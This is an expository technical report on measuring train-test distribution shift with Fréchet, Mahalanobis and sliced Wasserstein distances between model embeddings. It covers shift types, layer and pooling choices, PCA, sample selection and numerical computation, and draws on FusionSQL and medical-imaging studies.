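# Measuring train-test mismatch with Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein distances between hidden representations

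## What the three distances are for

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on, including differences in which inputs occur, how often they occur, and what the right output is for each. It often makes a model less accurate. One way to measure it is to run both sets of data through the model, record the internal numbers the model computes for each input, and measure the distance between the two resulting clouds of points. A Fréchet term, a Mahalanobis term and a sliced Wasserstein term each measure this distance, and can be listed together as a shift descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises the difference between the clouds.

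Such a summary is most useful when the new data has no labels (the right output for each input), because a team can't score the model and has to judge from the inputs how different the new data is and whether to worry. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They argued that outcomes arrive too late for a hospital to wait until accuracy visibly falls, so they built a monitor that compares new patients with the training patients without using outcomes. Labels take longer to arrive in fraud detection, because they depend on disputed charges and investigations. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days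 for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

A text-to-SQL model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Each label is a correct query that a person has to write, run and check. In *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that data owners may refuse to share labels for privacy reasons and that databases can change faster than annotators work. A team without labels must either delay deployment or deploy the model with no reliable estimate of its accuracy. The paper's system, FusionSQL, estimates the accuracy from the three distances.

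### From inputs to clouds of points

Each layer of a neural network takes in numbers and computes new ones. The numbers between the input and the answer are the network's hidden representations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one list of numbers per token at every layer, so a longer question produces more lists. Pooling reduces these to a single list of fixed length. Mean pooling, the usual choice and the one used in FusionSQL, averages the lists entry by entry.

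The pooled list is the input's embedding, a vector of $D$ numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with $D$ axes. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the models Pham and colleagues tested, $D$ is 8,192. The rest of this report compares the source sample $S$, which contains the embeddings of $n$ training inputs, with the target sample $T$, which contains the embeddings of $m$ new inputs.

The simplest description of a cloud is its mean, the average of each coordinate, which marks the centre. Variance measures spread along one coordinate as the average squared deviation from the mean. The points 0, 1 and 2 have mean 1 and variance 2/3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the data.

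Covariance describes how two coordinates vary together. It is the average, over all points, of one coordinate's deviation from its mean times the other's. Height and weight have positive covariance, since tall people tend to be heavier. The covariance matrix is a $D \times D$ table of the covariances between all pairs of coordinates, with the variances on the diagonal. At $D = 8{,}192$ the table has about 67 million entries, which makes it hard to work with, so some versions of the distances, called diagonal variants, keep only the diagonal and ignore how coordinates vary together.

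A Gaussian distribution is the bell curve. In many dimensions it is a cloud that is densest at the mean and thins out in ellipsoids, and the covariance matrix sets their widths and tilt. The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, but they don't determine other distributions. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three distributions that have the same mean and the same variance along each axis but plainly different shapes. Embeddings may not be Gaussian, so comparing only their means and covariances can miss real differences.

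### Which shifts a distance between embeddings can register

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the right output. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor changes, and most of the literature does something similar.

- **Covariate shift** changes $P(X)$, the mix of inputs, and leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pictures are darker.
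- **Label shift** changes $P(Y)$, the mix of right answers, and leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ alone. In winter a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu, though a flu patient looks the same as in summer.
- **Concept shift** changes $P(Y \mid X)$, the right answer for a given input. A flat at a certain rent counted as expensive fifteen years ago and counts as cheap today.

The terms for these shifts vary. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as names for label shift. Work on data streams tends to call a change in $P(X)$ virtual drift and a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ real drift, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines concept shift only as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, while some other definitions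 also require $P(X)$ to stay fixed. Pure concept shift, in which $P(X)$ does not change at all, matters most for what follows.

A fixed model computes an embedding from the input, not the label, so a distance between two sets of input embeddings can respond only to a change in $P(X)$. This makes covariate shift the natural target.

Label shift usually changes the distances too, because it changes the mix of inputs. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If the share of flu patients rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%, even though the fever rate within each group stays the same. The distances miss label shift only if the groups look alike in the embeddings.

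These distances can't detect pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs don't. Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million Lending Club loans spanning 11 years, using four monitors that tracked the input features and the model's scores, confidence and prediction entropy (spread). When he changed how outcomes depended on the loan features but left the features alone, none of the monitors changed at all in any time window. The monitors don't use outcomes, so this result was guaranteed and is more a check on the set-up than a discovery. For the same reason, neither more unlabelled data nor a better distance would help. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also states that only drift that alters the inputs can be detected without labels.

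Measuring concept shift requires labels from both the source and target data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines covariate shift as a transport distance between inputs, which can be raw inputs or learned representations. Estimating this distance requires no labels. Computing it also pairs source inputs with mostly nearby target inputs, and Chen and Xia measure concept shift by comparing the label distributions within each pair.

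In real cases, the type of shift is rarely obvious. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose from 9% three weeks before to 21% three weeks after, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Sepsis may have become more common among those admitted (label shift), the remaining patients may have been a different and sicker group (covariate shift), or a new illness may have produced the same vital signs without sepsis (concept shift). Telling these explanations apart requires looking at diagnoses, because neither alert counts nor a distance between embeddings can separate them.

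There is a second gap on the input side, because a model can map two quite different inputs to nearly the same embedding. Any distance computed on the embeddings will then miss a change from one input to the other. "In principle" therefore means "provided that the chosen layer preserves the difference".

### Optimal transport in one dimension and in many

Two of the three distances are based on optimal transport, which *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes as comparing distributions by asking how mass should move. The standard picture is two piles of dirt. There are many ways to rearrange the first pile into the second, and moving a shovelful takes more effort the further it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the total effort of the rearrangement that takes the least effort.

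Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, distinguishes two versions of the optimal transport problem. In Gaspard Monge's older version, all the dirt at one spot must go to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich allowed it to be split between several destinations. This matters in practice because source and target samples seldom have the same size, which makes a one-to-one matching impossible.

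Let the source points be 0, 1 and 2 and the target points 1, 2 and 3, with equal weight on each. One way to match them moves every point up by 1. Another leaves 1 and 2 where they are and moves 0 to 3. The average distance moved is 1 in both cases, but the average squared distance is $(1+1+1)/3 = 1$ for the first and $(9+0+0)/3 = 3$ for the second. Squaring gives long moves more weight, and the matching that keeps the points in order is the only one of the six possible one-to-one matchings that minimises the average squared distance.

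The 2-Wasserstein distance, written $W_2$, is the square root of the average squared cost, so here $W_2^2 = 1$ and $W_2 = 1$. On a line, the best matching always pairs points in sorted order, smallest with smallest, next with next, and so on.

In that example the whole cloud shifted sideways, so comparing the means would have detected the change. A second example has source points −1, −1, 1, 1 and target points −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 (the outer two are $\pm\sqrt{2}$). Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so a distance based only on mean and variance is zero. Sorting both sets and matching the points in order gives $W_2^2 \approx 0.59$, because the source has two lumps, the target has a lump in the middle, and turning one arrangement into the other requires moving mass.

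Points with thousands of coordinates have no single order to sort by. Bischoff and colleagues report that the computation needed for an exact matching grows with the cube of the number of points, while the computation for sorting grows only slightly faster than the number of points. They also warn that estimates of the full Wasserstein distance are biased and approach the true value exponentially more slowly as the number of dimensions rises. The second problem is probably worse at 8,192 dimensions, because faster computers don't fix it. Two shortcuts avoid the full calculation. One replaces each cloud with a Gaussian, for which the distance has an exact formula. The other projects both clouds onto many lines, sorts along each line, and averages the results.

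### The three terms and their origin

The Fréchet term measures whether the centre or overall spread of the data has changed. It fits a Gaussian to each sample and takes the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. The Mahalanobis term indicates how much of the new data falls where training data was thin. It summarises how far the target points lie from the source mean, in units of the source's own spread. The sliced Wasserstein term detects changes in the shape of the distribution, including those that leave the mean and variance unchanged. It averages the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance over many directions, called slices.

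The combination of the three distances comes from FusionSQL, which Pham and colleagues published in March 2026, but the distances are much older. Wu traces the Fréchet distance to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet on the distance between two probability distributions. Dowson and Landau later extended it to multivariate Gaussians. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced his distance in 1936. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, traces slicing to 2011 work in computer graphics by Julien Rabin and colleagues.

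### Detecting, describing and predicting

People use distances like these for three purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Detecting a shift means deciding whether two samples differ more than they would by chance. Two random halves of the same training set are already some distance apart, so a raw distance means little without this no-shift baseline. A detected shift can also be real but make no practical difference. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant but none of the differences mattered to operations.

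The reason for using three distances is to describe what kind of shift took place. Pham and colleagues read the Fréchet term as global drift, the Mahalanobis term as tail risk (rare queries on which the model is likely to fail) and the sliced Wasserstein term as structural reorganisation. Such a description can be valuable even when labels exist. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, list several situations that a hospital may face. If labels are slow to arrive, staff can use detected drift to decide when to pay for a fresh evaluation. If labels are available and accuracy has visibly dropped, detection is no longer needed, but data on the drift may help to explain the drop.

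The most ambitious use is predicting lost accuracy, and the evidence from hospitals is mixed. Kore and colleagues followed a classifier that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images from before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital system in Ontario. Their detector flagged the arrival of the disease after some delay, but the classifier's AUROC, a standard score for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, barely changed. Subasri and colleagues, however, found a drop in performance. The number of certain blood tests changed at one of the Toronto hospitals, their monitor detected the shift, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Both teams measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, so neither result directly tests the Fréchet, Mahalanobis or sliced Wasserstein distances. These distances have the same limitation, though,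 because a distance between inputs doesn't show which changes reduce the model's accuracy. Learning this requires datasets on which the model's accuracy is already known, so FusionSQL trains a small regression network on 30,000 sets of synthetic examples with known answers.

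## Choosing the model, the layer and the samples

Before computing any of the three distances, a team has to decide which model produces the embeddings, which layer to read, how to pool, whether to rescale the vectors, and which examples to use as the source sample. These decisions can change the result more than a real shift does. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) measured the Fréchet distance between two separate halves of one collection of breast-tissue images, using six encoders (networks that turn an input into an embedding). There was no shift between the halves, yet the distances ranged from 5.9 to 175.2. The number of dimensions didn't explain the spread, since the largest value came from an encoder with 1,280 dimensions and one of the smallest from an encoder with 2,048.

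### The deployed model or a separate encoder

The deployed model's own hidden representations are the obvious choice. The model computes its answers from them, so a difference that affects the answers must appear in them somewhere, though pooling may average it away. Pham and colleagues use them for every neural text-to-SQL model they test. Using them requires access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs seldom give. Retraining also changes the representation space, so distances measured on different versions of a model can't be compared.

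A separate encoder avoids both problems. Pham and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, for ATHENA, ATHENA++ and SQLizer, because these older text-to-SQL systems aren't neural networks and have no hidden representations. But a separate encoder may respond to differences that don't affect the deployed model and miss some that do.

For video, the standard Fréchet distance uses features from I3D, a network for recognising human actions. Ge and colleagues (2024) distorted real clips either identically in every frame or with an equally strong distortion that changed from frame to frame, which made the clips flicker. The flicker barely increased the distance in I3D features, but it had a larger effect in features from VideoMAE-v2, another video model. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits the I3D and VideoMAE-v2 distances into contributions from separate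 directions in the features. With I3D, directions related to the look of single frames contributed more to the flickering clips' distance from real video than directions related to flicker did, while with VideoMAE-v2 the flicker directions contributed more.

Language models differ in the same way. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou et al., 2023) compared tweets from the training and test sets of Sentiment140, which were collected by different methods. The two sets separated clearly in the embeddings of GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B, but partly overlapped in those of RoBERTa-base and Falcon 1B. The comparison was made by eye on two-dimensional plots, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

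Bhat and colleagues quantified the disagreement between encoders by measuring the distance between their in-house images and a public archive. They divided each encoder's distance by its own no-shift baseline to remove differences in units. The result was 16 to 17 times the baseline for three encoders and 7 to 8 times for the other three. Neither group is wrong, since an encoder that is less sensitive to differences between laboratories may be better for diagnosis but worse for detecting a change of laboratory.

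The Fréchet distance also varies between versions of the same encoder. *GPIC* (2026) tested eight versions of the image encoder DINOv2 and found that the distance changed with the model's size and with whether it had "registers", extra tokens that suppress abnormally large values. Scores for the same image sets had an average correlation of 0.85 across the eight versions, so the versions mostly ranked the sets similarly, but their raw values weren't interchangeable.

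The deployed model's own representations are probably the better default for predicting accuracy, but a fixed separate encoder is the better default for tracking incoming data across several versions of a model.

### Which layer to read

FusionSQL reads the last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, give some reason to look at others. They studied image classifiers on data where the mix of groups changes between training and testing, and scored how sensitive each layer $l$ is to the change:

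$$\mathrm{sens}_l=\left|\,1-\frac{\mathrm{dist}_l(\text{train},\text{test})}{\mathrm{dist}_l(\text{train},\text{train})}\,\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}_l$ is the mean squared Euclidean distance over all pairs of points. Both sets come from the same group, such as blond men in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. A score of 0 means that test points are as far from training points as training points are from each other. For minority groups, the score was much higher at the penultimate layer (the last one before the classifier) than at the intermediate layers.

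Uselis and Oh wanted features that hold up under shift, so they preferred layers with low sensitivity. When they trained new classifiers on training data only, accuracy on the worst-served group in CelebA was 56% with the penultimate layer and 82% with the best intermediate layer. For measuring shift, low sensitivity is a drawback because an insensitive layer can hide the change. The sensitivity score can also be 0 when the test cloud has moved. The mean squared distance between points from two clouds equals the sum of their total variances plus the squared distance between their means, so a drop in the test cloud's variance can cancel the effect of its moved mean.

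In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) wanted a signal that grows as an input departs from the training data, so that a model can fall back on a cautious default prediction. They report that in deeper networks the squared Mahalanobis distance gave a better signal when averaged over intermediate layers than when taken from the last layer alone. For ViT-B/16, an image transformer, they averaged over all 12 blocks and the final normalisation layer.

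The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Uselis and Oh's score divides by a layer's overall spread, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. The Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its own variance, so a small movement counts as large in a direction where the training data hardly varies. Averaging over layers may also detect shifts such as blur or noise that are clear in early layers and fade in later ones. But TrustMix scores single inputs, and the gain may not carry over to distances between whole samples. Averaged over the training points, a layer's squared Mahalanobis distance equals its number of dimensions, so a plain average over layers gives wide layers more weight. Dividing each layer's squared distance by its width corrects this.

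No single layer is always best. In Uselis and Oh's experiments, the best layer for classification varied by dataset. A team can choose a layer by trying several on shifts it already understands. It should do this before looking at the target sample, because trying every layer on the target and reporting the largest distance will make almost any sample appear shifted.

### Pooling, and what it lets in

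Mean pooling makes the spread of the embeddings depend on question length. If token vectors varied independently, the variance of their average would be inversely proportional to their number, so doubling the length of the questions would halve the variance of their embeddings. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect is weaker, but a difference in length between training and test questions can still appear as a difference in spread.

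Averaging over all the prompt's tokens also gives longer parts of the prompt more weight. A text-to-SQL prompt normally includes the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns. If the question takes 30 tokens and the schema 970, the question contributes only 3% of the average, and the distance mostly reflects differences between databases. Averaging over the question's tokens alone gives a different and sometimes more useful measurement.

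The usual alternative is the last token's vector. In most language models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole input. But the last token is also where the prompt template ends, and small changes in format can change its vector. Pham and colleagues attribute the poor results of last-token embeddings from Qwen2.5-72B with the three non-neural systems to this sensitivity. On Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 12.8 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for BERT encodings. The encoder changed along with the pooling, so this is weak evidence about pooling alone. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained simple classifiers on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden representations to tell true statements from false ones. They compared training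 on the last token, on the average and on every token separately, and chose the average.

With any pooling method, a team can check for format effects by putting the source questions into the target's prompt template and measuring how far their representations move. If that distance is close to the distance between source and target, the template may explain most of the shift.

Inputs with several parts raise a similar problem. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far various sets of questions about pictures lie from a model's training set, based on the images, the questions and both together.

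| Dataset | Images | Questions | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation set (same source as the training data) | 27.8 | 38.7 | 34.8 |
| IV-VQA (objects erased from the images) | 27.2 | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| TextVQA (questions about writing in the image) | 28.9 | 47.1 | 45.7 |

TextVQA is close to the training data in its image embeddings but far from it in its question embeddings. The joint embedding can be used to detect this shift, but not to tell whether it comes from the images or the questions. The image distance for IV-VQA is slightly lower than for the ordinary validation set, so erasing objects from the images apparently hardly changed their embeddings.

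Pooling can also hide how items are grouped. Pathology slides are so large that software cuts them into tiles. Bhat and colleagues built two collections with the same overall mix of tiles but a different mix within each slide. A distance computed over all tiles at once can't detect that difference. With an encoder that produces one vector per slide, the distance rose about 320-fold.

### Scale and effective dimension

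Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over all coordinates, so the coordinates with the largest values dominate it. Suppose one coordinate of an 8,192-dimensional embedding has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the other 8,191 have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate then accounts for 99% of the total variance. If it drifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, it adds 10,000 to the squared distance between the means, which is more than the 8,191 added when all the others shift by a full standard deviation each.

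Real models come close to this. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a layer of the language model XLNet in which Euclidean distance in effect measured a single coordinate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B only reached 30 to 40 in the final layers. In the models with huge activations, one or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while the other models needed hundreds of directions.

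*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found coordinates in Gemma-3 models that were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the similarity between languages, so it set them to zero before comparing. A gentler remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the source, which keeps the coordinate and removes only its excess weight. This rescaling changes the Fréchet and sliced Wasserstein terms but not the Mahalanobis term, which already divides by the source's spread.

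But equal weight for every coordinate has its own cost. Ying and colleagues found that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B's 8,192-dimensional space. Effective dimension is, roughly, the number of directions that carry most of the variance. Definitions vary, and a common one is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. It equals $D$ when all the variances are equal, and about 1.02 in the example with one huge coordinate. Ying and colleagues argue that the thousands of directions with little variance mostly add noise. Their evidence is that a similarity measure weighted by the data's covariance predicted almost perfectly how well a classifier trained on one kind of statement worked on another ($R^2 = 0.98$), while ordinary cosine similarity did much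 worse ($R^2 = 0.56$). The figure of 100 belongs to their data as much as to the model. More varied text would probably fill more dimensions.

### What PCA keeps and discards

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of embeddings varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. Keeping the first $k$ directions turns each embedding into $k$ numbers. Pham and colleagues use PCA to reduce 8,192 dimensions to 4 for their worked examples. PCA preserves differences along the kept directions and discards differences at right angles to them, so Euclidean distances between embeddings can shrink but not grow.

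PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can discard a direction in which the source hardly varies but the new data differ. For example, a source in three dimensions might have variance 4 along the first axis, 1 along the second and 0 along the third, with a target that is identical except that every point sits 5 units further along the third axis. PCA fitted on the source with $k=2$ drops the third axis, so the two clouds coincide and all three distances show no shift.

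Fitting PCA on source and target together usually solves this. With equal numbers of points, the displacement gives the third axis a variance of 6.25, which makes it the leading component. But if only 1% of the pooled points come from the target, the variance is about 0.25 and PCA drops the axis again. The two samples should therefore have equal weight in the fit. A joint fit also gives each target its own axes, which makes distances to different targets hard to compare. A team that needs fixed axes can fit PCA on the source alone and report a fourth number to measure what the projection discards from the target. This number is found by subtracting the source mean from each target embedding and averaging the squared length of the discarded part. In the example it is 25 for the target and 0 for the source.

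Dimensionality reduction can preserve much of the difference between two sets of samples, because that difference is often concentrated in a few directions. Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real photographs and found that three of 2,048 directions carried 30.3% of the Fréchet distance. However, they selected those directions by their contribution to the distance, whereas PCA selects directions by variance.

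### The source sample

The real training data is the natural source of reference samples, and FusionSQL uses it. However, the model was fitted to those examples, so its representations of new data from the same distribution may differ. Uselis and Oh suspect that final-layer features are over-specialised to the training data, possibly because networks memorise examples from small groups. A held-out split from the same distribution avoids this because it was not used in training. It is the better source if it is clearly further from the training data than two halves of the training data are from each other.

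Sometimes neither is available. Vargas and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose the details of pretraining data. A reasonable proxy is a labelled set on which the team has measured the model's accuracy. The distance then measures how far the new data is from conditions where the accuracy is known, which may be more useful. Public datasets are riskier, since an encoder may have trained on them. Bhat and colleagues made their in-house images the main reference because the public archive overlapped with the training data of at least one encoder.

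Sample sizes vary widely. Ziomek and colleagues found that 1% of ImageNet's training data, about 13,000 images, was enough to estimate means and covariances. Pham and colleagues drew up to 10,000 examples per synthetic target. Their accuracy estimates were off by about 6 percentage points with 2,000 examples and improved with more. Bhat and colleagues used 25,000 samples on each side of every comparison, because small samples inflate the Fréchet distance. A full covariance matrix in $D$ dimensions can't be inverted if it is estimated from $D$ or fewer points, so many target samples are too small at 8,192 dimensions.

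The number of rows can overstate how much data there is. Spider has 10,181 questions but only 200 databases and 5,693 distinct queries. A random split puts questions about the same database on both sides, so the halves look closer than two sets of unrelated databases would. Splitting by database is fairer when the target will contain new databases. Bhat and colleagues similarly kept all tiles from one slide on the same side. A team should normally remove exact duplicates that appear in both samples, because they lower the distance. Repeats within the target may be real, since many users ask the same question, and deleting them changes the distribution under study.

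### What to record

Two measurements are comparable only if these match, or if someone has checked that the difference doesn't matter:

- the exact model or encoder, with its version, size and variant;
- the layer or layers, and how the distances from several layers were combined;
- the pooling method, the tokens it covers, the prompt template and the length at which inputs are cut off;
- any rescaling or removal of coordinates, and for PCA the number of components, the share of variance kept and the data used for the fit;
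- the origin and dates of both samples, $n$ and $m$, the number of distinct groups (databases, patients, slides) and the rule for duplicates;
- the numerical precision, since 16-bit floating-point numbers near 8,000 are at least 4 apart;
- the no-shift baseline under the same settings.

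## Computing the Fréchet term

The Fréchet term, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians fitted to the two samples, has an exact formula. If $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the source sample, and $\mu_T$ and $\Sigma_T$ those of the target sample, the term is

$$F(S,T)=\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2\left(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

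The first part is the squared straight-line distance between the two centres. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_S)$ is the source's total variance. The power ½ stands for the matrix square root, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself.

The last piece is easiest to understand in one dimension. Suppose a matching pairs each source point with a target point, and the paired values have correlation $r$. The average squared gap within the pairs is

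$$(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_T^2-2r\,\sigma_S\sigma_T,$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations. Only $r$ depends on the matching, so the cheapest matching is the one with the highest correlation. For two Gaussians, pairing in sorted order reaches $r=1$, and the cost falls to $(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2+(\sigma_S-\sigma_T)^2$. In many dimensions, the trace of the matrix square root takes the place of $\sigma_S\sigma_T$. It is the largest total covariance that any matching can produce between the paired points. If the two samples have the same covariance matrix, the whole trace part is zero and only the distance between the means remains.

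### From Fréchet's 1957 paper to image scores

The one-dimensional argument comes from Fréchet's 1957 paper. As Wu recounts, Fréchet considered two random numbers with known separate distributions, and took the smallest average gap between them over every way in which they could occur together. He credited the idea to his friend Paul Lévy. The result was a simple formula for any two distributions that have the same shape and differ only in location and scale, and his examples included the normal, Laplace and uniform distributions. (Fréchet's name also belongs to an older distance between curves, from his 1906 thesis, which is a different thing.)

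In *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, Dowson and Landau (1982) derived the matrix formula and showed that the square root of its trace part is itself a distance between covariance matrices. The formula is also exact for some other families, such as uniform distributions on ellipsoids, as long as both distributions belong to the same family.

In 2017, Martin Heusel and colleagues used the formula to score image generators. They ran real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and compared the two sets of 2,048-dimensional features. The result is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is normally better. Despite its name, FID is the squared distance. Later versions for video, audio and protein structures mainly change the encoder. Most of what researchers know about the Fréchet term's behaviour comes from this work, in which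 real images are the source sample and generated images are the target.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to distribution shift. It compared the internal statistics of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 95 corrupted versions of them.

### The steps and the numerical repairs

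1. Average the embeddings in each sample to get $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$.
2. Convert the embeddings to 64-bit numbers, subtract the means and compute the covariance matrices $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$.
3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\Sigma_S$. Set any slightly negative eigenvalues to zero, since they are rounding errors. Take the square roots of the eigenvalues and rebuild the matrix to get $\Sigma_S^{1/2}$.
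4. Multiply out $\Sigma_S^{1/2}\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{1/2}$, find its eigenvalues, set negative ones to zero, and add up their square roots. Call the sum $K$.
5. The Fréchet term is $\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_S)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)-2K$.

A team that measures many targets against one source can store $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S^{1/2}$ and reuse them.

Dowson and Landau's abstract gives the last term as $\mathrm{Tr}\left((\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right)$, and so does the documentation of PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance*, which takes the two means and covariance matrices as inputs. The value is the same because the two matrix products have the same eigenvalues. But $\Sigma_S\Sigma_T$ is generally not symmetric, and Lee and Kim note that most implementations pass it to a general-purpose square-root routine, which can return spurious imaginary parts when the product is singular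 (has no inverse).

A common fix is to discard the imaginary parts if they are small and stop with an error otherwise. The reference code for the protein version does this in a 32-dimensional space. Lee and Kim found that the code failed on a set of 32 structures and worked on a set of 40.

Another repair is to add a ridge, a small number such as $10^{-6}$, to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices so that neither is singular. This changes the answer slightly. A direction in which the source has variance 0.01 and the target has none should contribute 0.01, but with the ridge it contributes 0.0098. If the source variance is only 0.0001, the ridge makes the contribution 18% too small. The eigenvalue method above needs neither repair, and it is essentially what Lee and Kim use.

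The Fréchet term never requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, so it can be computed even when the target has fewer points than dimensions, although sampling noise still inflates the value. Lee and Kim computed it for 467 protein structures in 1,536 dimensions. For small samples, $K$ can be computed without forming the covariance matrices. If the rows of the $n\times D$ matrix $X$ are the centred source embeddings and the rows of the $m\times D$ matrix $Y$ are the centred target embeddings, then $K$ is the sum of the singular values of $XY^\top/\sqrt{(n-1)(m-1)}$. With 10,000 source points, 500 target points and 8,192 dimensions, this matrix has 5 million entries, while each covariance matrix has 67 million and takes up about half a gigabyte.

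### The diagonal variant and a worked example

The diagonal variant applies the one-dimensional formula to each coordinate:

$$F_{\text{diag}}(S,T)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[(\mu_{S,i}-\mu_{T,i})^2+(\sigma_{S,i}-\sigma_{T,i})^2\right].$$

The diagonal approximation needs only a mean and a standard deviation per coordinate, so it is fast to compute at any $D$. It never exceeds the full Fréchet term, and the two are equal when both covariance matrices are diagonal.

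If a two-dimensional source has mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 1, and no correlation, its standard deviations are 2 and 1. If the target is the same distribution shifted by 1 along either axis, the Fréchet term is 1, although the shift is half a standard deviation along the first axis and a full one along the second. If the mean stays the same and both standard deviations halve, the term is $(2-1)^2+(1-0.5)^2=1.25$, of which the wider axis contributes 1. The diagonal variant gives the same answers because none of these cases has correlations.

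Now suppose the source has the identity covariance matrix (two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1), and the target has the same mean and variances but a correlation of 0.8. The source is a round cloud and the target is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The target's covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so the full Fréchet term is

$$2+2-2\left(\sqrt{1.8}+\sqrt{0.2}\right)\approx 0.42.$$

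The diagonal variant is 0, because each coordinate on its own hasn't changed.

This loss matters because the full formula is good at detecting changes in correlations. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared 12 existing methods on eight kinds of artificial change to image features, with 200 images per sample and 128 dimensions. FID detected the change in linear correlations 87% of the time, more often than any of the other 11. Rotating both samples onto the principal axes of the pooled data before computing the diagonal variant partly fixes the problem. In the example, the rotated axes run along and across the ellipse, and the diagonal variant then recovers the whole 0.42. With real data, it recovers the full value only if the two covariance matrices share the same axes.

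FusionSQL uses a diagonal version of the Fréchet distance. Pham and colleagues state that it uses the variance of each coordinate and includes the squared distance between the means and "variance-ratio terms", but they give no formula for those terms. They could mean $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_S^2$, its logarithm, or $(1-\sigma_T/\sigma_S)^2$. When the variances are equal, the first is 1 and the other two are 0. Multiplying every embedding by 10 would multiply the mean part by 100 and leave the ratios unchanged, so the balance between the two depends on the scale of the model's embeddings. The small regression network trained on top can learn to compensate for a fixed scale, but the standard diagonal variant may still not match FusionSQL's number. The paper links to code that may show which formula it uses.

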